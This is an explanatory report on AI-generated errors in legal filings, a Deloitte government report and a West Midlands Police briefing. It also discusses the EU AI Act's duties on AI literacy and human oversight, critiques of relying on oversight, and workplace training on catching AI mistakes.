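The list of corrections suggests that this comparison did not happen consistently. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across several documents. One fixed a motion that had cited a 2014 decision in volume 503 of the bankruptcy reports instead of a 2016 decision in volume 543. Others fixed section numbers and the titles of human rights reports. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found more small errors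 that it did not attribute to AI. Its citation review had therefore missed ordinary human mistakes as well as more serious ones introduced by AI.

Sullivan & Cromwell's training may have been useful despite this one failure, because its lawyers may have caught many other invented citations before filing, and the public would never hear about those. In July, Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reported a similar apology to a Delaware court from another large firm, Richards, Layton & Finger.

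### Research tools made for lawyers

Many products built for legal research use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of real legal documents and gives the model what it finds. A firm that uses one of these instead of ChatGPT should see fewer invented cases, but the model can still misread a document or draw on an irrelevant one.

*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites, found that AI legal research tools, including products from Lexis and Westlaw, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors may have been something other than invented cases. At the 17% rate, if errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of receiving at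 least one faulty answer.

Those figures describe earlier versions of the products, and today's rates may be much lower, but the risk remains. Vaquill describes an appeal decided in April 2026, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from Westlaw's owner. The court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal publishers. Vaquill counted 587 American cases involving a lawyer, and the tool is named in 117 of them. Of those, about 57 involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers. These numbers don't show which kind of tool is safer, because they depend on how many lawyers use each.

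Marketing by legal tech vendors may have made lawyers less careful. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review by Charlotin, who found that most of the main vendors had overstated how well their products avoided hallucinations and later backed away from those claims, at least implicitly. Charlotin has developed his own citation checker, so he also has a stake in the subject.

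### Professional duties, certificates and courses

American lawyers already had a duty to check their citations before ChatGPT existed, because they owe their clients competent work and must be honest with the court. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's largest national body, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to Vaquill, the opinion tells managers to set clear policies on AI and makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. That flexibility makes sense for a summary of a lawyer's own notes, but every citation in a court filing needs checking, since any one of them could be false. The ABA Journal reports that a speaker at an ABA conference told lawyers to verify every piece of information they submit to a court.

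Some courts have also considered requiring a certificate. The appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had earlier proposed that everyone filing a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-generated text. It received 13 comments, many from people who argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. Florida's Supreme Court did adopt a requirement in May 2026: filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Florida's wording seems better because it also covers human errors and doesn't require anyone to work out which sentences came from AI.

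Courts also order lawyers to take courses as a penalty. A Texas lawyer had to pay $2,000 and take a course on AI in legal practice (Wilbur, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, 2026). In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and to create procedures at her firm to prevent a repeat (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). The procedures may matter more than the course, because a lawyer just sanctioned for fake citations already knows that AI invents them. The Maine lawyer's firm lacked a step that would stop them from being filed.

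There is little evidence on whether any of this reduces errors. Elrod notes that the problem had grown despite news stories, appeals from judges and continuing legal education (the courses lawyers take after they qualify), but it might have grown faster without them. The fall in cases during 2026 is equally hard to interpret, because lawyers were hearing more warnings while the models improved. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one with four in 30 days, but that does not show how lawyers behave after a course.

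Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives a discouraging example from a federal district court in Texas. In May the court issued an order warning people to check AI output. In July one of its judges sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opposing lawyers had supplied.

Florida's new rule makes a better test possible. Researchers could run the citations in a sample of filings through an automated checker, before and after the rule took effect, and do the same in a state without such a rule. This would measure the rate of invented citations whether or not a judge noticed them. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a more modest proposal from Oliver Roberts, who wants courts to report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would improve the count of known cases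 but miss undetected ones.

### Why lawyers still skip the check

Ignorance explains some of the cases. In many of Pfefferkorn's, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a 2025 post about Charlotin's database, the programmer Simon Willison recalls expecting the publicity around *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Nearly all the known cases came afterwards. Some lawyers may have missed the news, but by February 2026 Elrod no longer accepted ignorance as an excuse. It is also a poor explanation for what happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, given the firm's training.

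Time pressure is more plausible there, since the firm was preparing an emergency motion. Pfefferkorn describes similar pressure in small practices, where lawyers have heavy caseloads, little support and sometimes illness or family duties. Lawyers were busy before AI too, but they usually had to find a case before they could cite it. An LLM supplies the citation first, so looking up the case becomes an extra task at the end, when the deadline is closest and the document already looks finished.

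Delegation adds to the risk, because each person can assume that someone else has checked. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with fake authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility. Wilbur reports that in Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal held a lawyer responsible for fake citations in a document that an outside contractor had drafted. The lawyer's ban on AI tools at his own firm did not prevent the error, because he was not the one using them.

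Above the Law suggests that something similar happens when software does more of the work. Lawyers join later, see a complete draft and edit it less strictly. Still, half the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were lawyers practising alone. Some may have relied on contractors or lawyers at other firms, but most probably had no colleague to hand the work to, so delegation cannot be the main cause across the profession.

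Penalties are often small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American cases involving a lawyer, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. If checking the citations in a brief takes two hours and the lawyer values her time at $300 an hour, the check costs her $600. A $3,000 fine would outweigh that only if skipping the check carried more than a 20% chance of being fined, and the real chance is probably far lower.

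Some penalties are much heavier. The largest in Vaquill's count is about $110,000, including legal fees. In October 2026 a New York judge who had already ended a case over fake citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Public embarrassment can also do more harm than the fine, as Sullivan & Cromwell discovered. But a penalty deters only people who realise they are taking a risk, so it won't deter a lawyer who believes a colleague has checked the citations.

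Courts can also make the check harder to skip. *Lawyer Ex Machina* reports a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished decision should have to attach a copy, which they would normally need to find first. The copy would also help judges and opponents who cannot find the decision on a free site. The requirement would not be enough by itself, because the lawyers in *Mata* also supplied copies. The court would need to know where each copy came from.

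## Official reports whose AI errors passed several reviews

Unlike court filings, official reports usually have no opposing side with a good reason to look up the cases or sources they cite. They go from the author to a supervisor and then to the client or committee that asked for them. In 2025, false material from AI tools got through this kind of review in a consultancy report for the Australian government and in a police briefing about a football match in Birmingham.

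### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for people on income support. The fee was about A$440,000.

In a letter of 2 September 2025, later released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte explained how AI had introduced errors. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that the department hosted. Just before issuing its reports, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two tasks outside that agreement: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting draft citations from a list of sources.

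A model used to complete citations can fill a gap with a plausible but wrong title or page number. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not seem to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. It quoted two sentences from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders in *Amato*, a leading case on robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. The orders contain neither the sentences nor those paragraphs.

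### Who checked the Deloitte report

According to Deloitte's letter, everyone on the team had received training in AI's limitations and in the importance of "reviewing all outputs against source materials". The team reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October the firm's chief executive gave a less favourable account, accepting in her letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It is unclear from either letter whether people compared each reference with its source and still missed invented books, in which case they needed a better method, or skipped the comparison, in which case they ignored what the course taught.

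Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) show that on 1 July a department official sent Deloitte 12 "initial formatting issues" with the draft, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The department had until the end of the next day to send further comments, and Deloitte then had one day to make changes. Checking links could not have exposed the references to Crawford's supposed books, because those references had no links.

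Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of suspect references. Crawford had already confirmed that she had not written the two books. The newspaper asked about the invented quotation five days later.

Officials later checked the references one by one. One of their lists has 45 entries and seems to cover the *Statement of Assurance*, a shorter companion report that Deloitte had issued on 18 June. They marked 13 entries for review, including four that they could not find. Most of the other nine had smaller faults, such as a wrong date or author's name. In the companion report, Deloitte claimed to have reviewed academic literature. Judging by the list, the footnote supporting that claim cited a book that officials could not find.

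### Deloitte's explanations and its defence

Deloitte first told the department that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. This was wrong, because the invented quotation was in the body of the report. In its September letter to the Finance Department, Deloitte acknowledged that AI had caused errors and said it had told the employment department about this.

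Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, disputed this in a reply of 8 September, which appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). She wrote that Deloitte had described the errors as poor transcription and had "at no point" blamed AI. Deloitte corrected its statement four days later. Rishniw also noted that the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and the firm repaid it.

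Deloitte sent the department a corrected report on 26 September. It disclosed the tool that the department had approved for analysing code, but not the use of MyAssist and ChatGPT that had led to the errors. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) reproduces a newspaper article in which Rudge concluded, from this disclosure and the kind of errors he had found, that AI had hallucinated the references. He was right that AI was responsible, but the disclosure concerned a different tool.

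Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte's claim is plausible for findings that came from analysing code and interviewing staff. But the firm based it on a review that it called independent, though the review took place under its own chief risk officer.

Rudge said that the new version often replaced one fake reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on particular evidence. The officials' list offers some support for Deloitte's account. Beside one of the nonexistent Crawford books, it gives as Deloitte's reference a work that Crawford had written with two colleagues. The AI may have garbled a source that the team had used, or Deloitte may have found a substitute afterwards. Deloitte could show which happened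 by publishing the source list and draft citations that it gave the AI.

### A football match that never took place

The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group that includes the city council and the police advised that no Maccabi fans should attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of violence when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

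Two official accounts explain how false claims entered the police's evidence. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the chief inspector of police forces. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) reports on an inquiry by members of Parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Police brief the safety group orally |
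| 9 October | The group's chair asks for clearer reasons to exclude away fans |
| 10 October | A commander replies with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, using some material from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group advises the ban |
| 24 October | Police give the group a written report that includes the nonexistent match |
| 1 December | Craig Guildford, the chief constable, denies to MPs that AI produced the match |
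| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI |
| 12 January | Guildford writes that the match came from Microsoft Copilot |

The 24 October report stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Someone in the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a search with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

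The commander responsible for planning the operation wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The force's dedicated intelligence structure should have validated the contents, but some of the material did not go through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report.

In November, after speaking to the Dutch police, the Sunday Times questioned the report's account of Amsterdam. By 1 December MPs were asking about the West Ham match. Guildford blamed "social media scraping". In January, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" previous matches. If so, the failed search should have been a warning that the match might not exist.

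Guildford wrote in a letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, that he had learned of the use of Copilot only the previous Friday. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. But others in the force already knew about the AI use when he gave evidence on 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He has since retired.

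### Whether the false claims led to the ban

The invented match could not have caused the original ban, because it appeared in the police's evidence eight days after it. But the match may have helped keep the ban in place, since the group's chair had promised to treat the written report as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

The false claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more, because the letter of 10 October came before the decision. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October. But he thought the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The committee, citing confidential evidence, traced some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam to Copilot, but did not publish a full list.

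People also introduced errors without AI. The written report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. Both inquiries concluded that the force showed confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Copilot's false results may have passed review partly because they supported what the commanders already thought of the fans.

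Guildford defended the ban as the result of "a very careful assessment". The police had good evidence that the match was risky, including intelligence that some local people had been urged to "arm themselves". Both inquiries accepted that the risk was real but criticised the force for exaggerating the part Maccabi fans had played in Amsterdam and failing to check its information.

### Reviewers who relied on one another

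Several people or groups could have stopped each document, but few of them had the job of verifying its sources.

| Reviewer | Purpose of the review | What happened to the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's team | Check AI output against sources | The team corrected some errors and missed others |
| Employment department | Comment on the draft before delivery | Its comments of 1 July covered links and page numbers |
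| Police intelligence staff | Validate information and intelligence | Some material bypassed them |
| Senior police officers | Approve the written report | They approved it with the false claims |
| Safety advisory group | Give advice on safety at the match | It relied on the police |

The employment department was paying for expert work, so it could reasonably assume that Deloitte had looked up its own references. The safety group's chair had asked the police for "robust" information and left them to verify it. The committee thought the group should have challenged the police more, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Birmingham's elected police and crime commissioner, who holds the chief constable to account, told MPs that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although in the same session he quoted a Dutch report that contradicted it.

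An author can make the same mistake in reverse, by assuming that a later reviewer will catch any errors. If three reviewers each look up a random half of the references, only about one reference in eight will go unchecked. But if each reviewer leaves the job to the other two, none will be checked, and the document will still have three approvals. An organisation can reduce this risk by recording who opened each source as well as who approved the report.

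### When reviewers don't know that AI was used

A reviewer who thinks a colleague compiled the references may look for misspelled names and wrong page numbers, because it seems safe to assume that the colleague had seen the books. If she knows that an LLM completed the citations, she has a reason to check whether the books exist. The employment department knew only that Deloitte was using AI to analyse code, so it had no particular reason to suspect the footnotes.

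In Birmingham, the committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell Guildford or his assistant chief constable. Guildford believed that the force did not use AI, which may have made him less likely to ask where the match had come from. A ban on AI can have the same effect if some staff use it anyway and have a reason to hide it.

Disclosing AI use does not guarantee a proper check, however. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a A$166,000 Deloitte study of a plan to merge three universities in Western Australia. Deloitte stated in the study that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still contained invented references, which critics first flagged on Reddit in October 2026. Guardian Australia then found that two costs adding up to A$659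 million appeared as a total of A$399 million. It is unclear whether AI caused that mistake. Deloitte called the false references minor. The state government, which wants a refund, was told that the errors did not change the findings.

If a firm says only that it used AI, the client does not know which passages to check. It would be more useful for the firm to mark the citations and summaries that AI changed, and to record who compared them with the originals.

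### What changed afterwards

Deloitte checked the references in the corrected Australian report by hand, without AI. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reported that the head of the employment department had told senators she believed the firm had disciplined staff. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the partner responsible was retiring. The Finance Department asked other agencies whether they had concerns about Deloitte's work, and in October 2025 it asked Deloitte how the firm knew there were no similar errors elsewhere. The next month, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a Deloitte report for a Canadian province that also cited fake studies.

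Australian officials have told large consultancies that they will have to disclose where they use generative AI on government contracts. The Finance Department's rules for its own work, dated March and April 2026, are less strict about disclosure. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that staff must take a course before using AI, but do not have to disclose routine drafting or summarising that a staff member reviews and approves. This exemption relies on the kind of review that failed at Deloitte, and someone shortening a summary of a court case might think it applied to them.

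In the police case, neither inquiry describes what AI training, if any, the staff had received. The committee recommended that the force promote transparency and attention to detail, and that the government consider how much safety groups should challenge the evidence they receive. None of its recommendations deals specifically with AI.

The IOPC, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating whether Guildford and the officer who led work on the written report failed to make sure the report was accurate. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

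## The European Union's duties on AI literacy and human oversight

Deloitte relied on staff training and human review to keep AI errors out of its report, but both failed. The European Union's AI Act makes both legal duties. Article 4 covers the AI literacy of staff, and Articles 14 and 26 cover human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The literacy duty applies far more widely than the oversight duty. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An accountancy firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot is a deployer. According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the European Commission has estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

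### How Article 4 changed

The original Article 4, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else using AI on their behalf. The level required depended on these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they used the AI, and whom it would affect.

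According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted to drop this duty and leave only an instruction to itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament refused and proposed a duty to "support" literacy, which the final text adopts almost word for word.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original duty starts to apply |
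| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to replace it with encouragement |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament votes to keep a duty on providers and deployers |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, approve the final text |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | The new Article 4 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | National enforcement starts |

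The wording now in force comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who use AI on their behalf. They do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

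The law firm CMS, discussing the original duty in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, explains that employers do not need formal certificates but should keep records of their training. It warns that employers who fail to comply could face action by national authorities or lawsuits from people affected. Enforcement may be uneven at first, because some countries were late in setting up the responsible authorities.

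### Whether the softer duty matters

The European Parliament and Council argue in the new regulation's preamble that a strict duty does not suit every organisation and particularly burdens smaller firms. But the old duty already allowed for such differences, so a bakery that used a chatbot for its newsletter never had to train people as thoroughly as a hospital did.

A better argument for the change is that the law never defined a sufficient level of AI literacy. An employer could train everyone and still not know whether it had complied, and regulators had no agreed test to apply. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German provider of free AI courses, welcomed the new wording as a pragmatic adjustment.

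The main argument against the change is that it lets employers rely on training that doesn't work. Under the old wording, a regulator or court could ask whether staff knew enough for their work. Now an employer can answer that it ran a course, even if the people who took it still accept citations that the AI invented. The timing makes this worse, because the same regulation postponed the stricter duties on high-risk systems. Until December 2027, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's main rule on reviewers' skills.

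Still, the old wording probably did little to help people catch errors. Sullivan & Cromwell's compulsory modules and Deloitte's training in AI's limitations would probably have satisfied either version if EU law had covered that work. The amendment mostly removes a legal argument that regulators and injured people could have used after training failed.

### What the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do

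The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, sets out what providers must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is stricter than Article 4. An employer that sends an overseer on a course has not met the Article 26 duty if she is still not competent afterwards, or if her manager won't let her overrule the system.

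The Act does not generally require a human in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that an overseer can monitor a system and step in when necessary without approving each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

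Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but they doubt that this puts the duty in the right place, because the deployer controls many of the bias's causes, such as workload and working conditions. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice is unlikely to be enough, since even a course did not fully protect the doctors in the Lahore planted-error trial.

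If a provider's software expresses doubt about every result, however, overseers may start rejecting correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep humans in charge of decisions, even if they make some errors.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

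### An employer using a recruitment tool today

Suppose that in December 2026 a private company in Spain uses an LLM-based tool to sort 400 job applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written with staff at an Italian bank, describes how such tools work. The software extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and produces a ranked shortlist. Recruiters make the final choice. Annex III covers AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so this tool is high-risk, but most of the duties for high-risk systems are still a year away.

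| Duty on the company | Legal source | Today | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support recruiters' AI literacy | AI Act, Article 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Not decide solely by automated means | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Assign competent overseers with authority and support | AI Act, Article 26 | No | Yes |
| Tell applicants about the high-risk system | AI Act, Article 26 | No | Yes |
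| Monitor the tool and suspend it if it presents a risk | AI Act, Article 26 | No | Yes |
| Keep the tool's logs for at least six months | AI Act, Article 26 | No | Yes |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Employment and anti-discrimination law also already apply to the company.

Some of the duties in the last column may never apply to this tool. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Vendors often update LLM-based tools, so it will matter whether a new underlying model counts as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

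*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, in the meantime, only contracts can settle whether the human check on a high-risk system is real. The Spanish company could, for example, insist on seeing the tool's error rates before buying it, and on the right to run its own tests.

It should also look at which applications its recruiters read. Suppose the shortlist has 20 names and the tool has wrongly ranked ten strong candidates among the other 380. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist cannot catch those errors, however well she understands automation bias. If she also read 38 of the 380 at random, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten, which would warn her that the ranking was unreliable. Reading the sample would also help with the GDPR, because an applicant in 300th place whose CV nobody opened could argue that software alone had rejected her.

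### No duty to measure the catch rate

None of the three articles requires anyone to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no minimum catch rate. Article 26 requires the people who oversee a system to be competent, but it doesn't prescribe a test of their competence.

Technical standards could add such a test. European standards bodies were still drafting them when Langer, Lazar and Baum published *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), which compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work and record whether they detect faulty output and override it correctly.

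A checklist is much cheaper than testing, which takes money and expertise that small firms may not have. An employer might also have to repeat the tests whenever the software or the staff changed. But the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment might have passed a checklist, even though they missed most of the software's errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer.

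For many decisions, it is hard to say what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this also makes automation bias hard to prove in court. A company, for example, rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. It can partly avoid this problem by adding invented applications to the pile, some with a clear qualification that the tool's score ignores, and counting how often recruiters notice it.

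### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that all of these policies wrongly assume people can reliably do what they require.

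Some of his evidence comes from people using algorithms at work. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which put more people in detention. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong. He says training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

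Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. It acknowledged the program's flaws but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the program cannot improve sentencing if it must not change any sentence.

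Oversight can also shift the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", not the software. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the software.

Green's claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The senior radiology residents largely resisted wrong risk estimates, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that governments should not assume oversight works until someone has tested it.

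Green calls the proposal institutional oversight. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify it in writing. Some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software. For other uses, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was reliable and suited to the decision. If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need experiments showing that they could oversee it and that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process, in which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

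This would slow the adoption of useful tools as well as harmful ones, and the decisions people made without AI in the meantime might be worse. The AI Act partly takes this approach. It bans some practices, and Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. But Articles 14 and 26 do not require a deployer to show, before it starts using a system, that its overseers can catch errors.

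### Accountability and the right to contest a decision

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it can also promote human dignity, legitimacy and accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says accountability requires being able to trace what a system does to a person who understood it and could influence it. A rejected applicant, for example, would then have someone to hold responsible.

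Accountability justifies human oversight only when the overseer has the time, knowledge and authority to catch errors. A recruiter with 15 seconds per CV and no authority to change the ranking can take the blame for a mistake but could not have prevented it. The EU's data protection supervisor warns against this in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), citing Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in an automated system the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

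The right to contest a decision is a stronger reply, because the person affected often knows exactly what is wrong. A recruiter skimming 400 CVs may not notice that the software missed a nursing licence, but the nurse will, and once she points it out, the recruiter can check it in a minute. A reviewer who catches few errors unprompted can therefore still be good at correcting them on appeal.

People may also care more about being able to object to a decision than about knowing that someone is supervising it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest decisions made an algorithmic procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured perceptions, not whether the decisions were better.

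Green objects that appeals burden people who have already been harmed, that many of them lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy can take a long time. To appeal, the nurse also has to know that software ranked her low, and why. Article 26 will require employers to tell applicants about a high-risk system, and Article 86 provides a right to an explanation. Neither helps an applicant who doesn't realise that the explanation is wrong, or who has already taken another job.

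## What workplace courses teach about AI's limits

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy but does not specify what to teach. Employers can write a course, buy one, or adapt one from a government or professional body. Five programmes from Britain and the United States mostly tell people about AI's errors and rarely have them practise looking for any. Research on cockpits and control rooms suggests that this practice is more useful than being told about errors, although the most relevant experiment was small.

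### Three ways to teach AI's limits

A course can warn people that AI makes mistakes. It can explain how and where a system fails, for example that a model may invent a plausible title when completing a reference. Or it can have people practise finding errors and then show them which ones they missed.

Suppose a team uses an LLM to summarise contracts. A course could warn staff to check each summary. It could also explain that the model may leave out exceptions, such as a clause that lets a supplier raise its prices after a year. In a practice session, staff would compare 20 summaries with the contracts, knowing that some had errors but not which ones, and then see the answers.

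Feedback matters because someone who misses an error at work usually never finds out. Practice also lets a trainer measure the share of errors people catch and the share of correct output they wrongly reject, and compare both before and after the course. One person's score is only a rough guide. On a test with ten errors, someone who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch at most two or at least eight about one time in nine. The average for a hundred employees is much more reliable.

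BCG's training included a warning and some practice in using GPT-4, but no practice in finding its errors. The Lahore doctors were still vulnerable to planted errors after a 20-hour course, so longer training alone does not guarantee that people will catch AI's mistakes.

### Five programmes compared

Three of the programmes are outlines for people who design courses. On 13 February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) published an AI literacy framework as voluntary guidance for employers, colleges and public agencies. Health Education England's *Foundational AI education for all healthcare workers* lists what National Health Service (NHS) staff should learn before any advanced training. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) sets out a syllabus on behalf of four professional societies.

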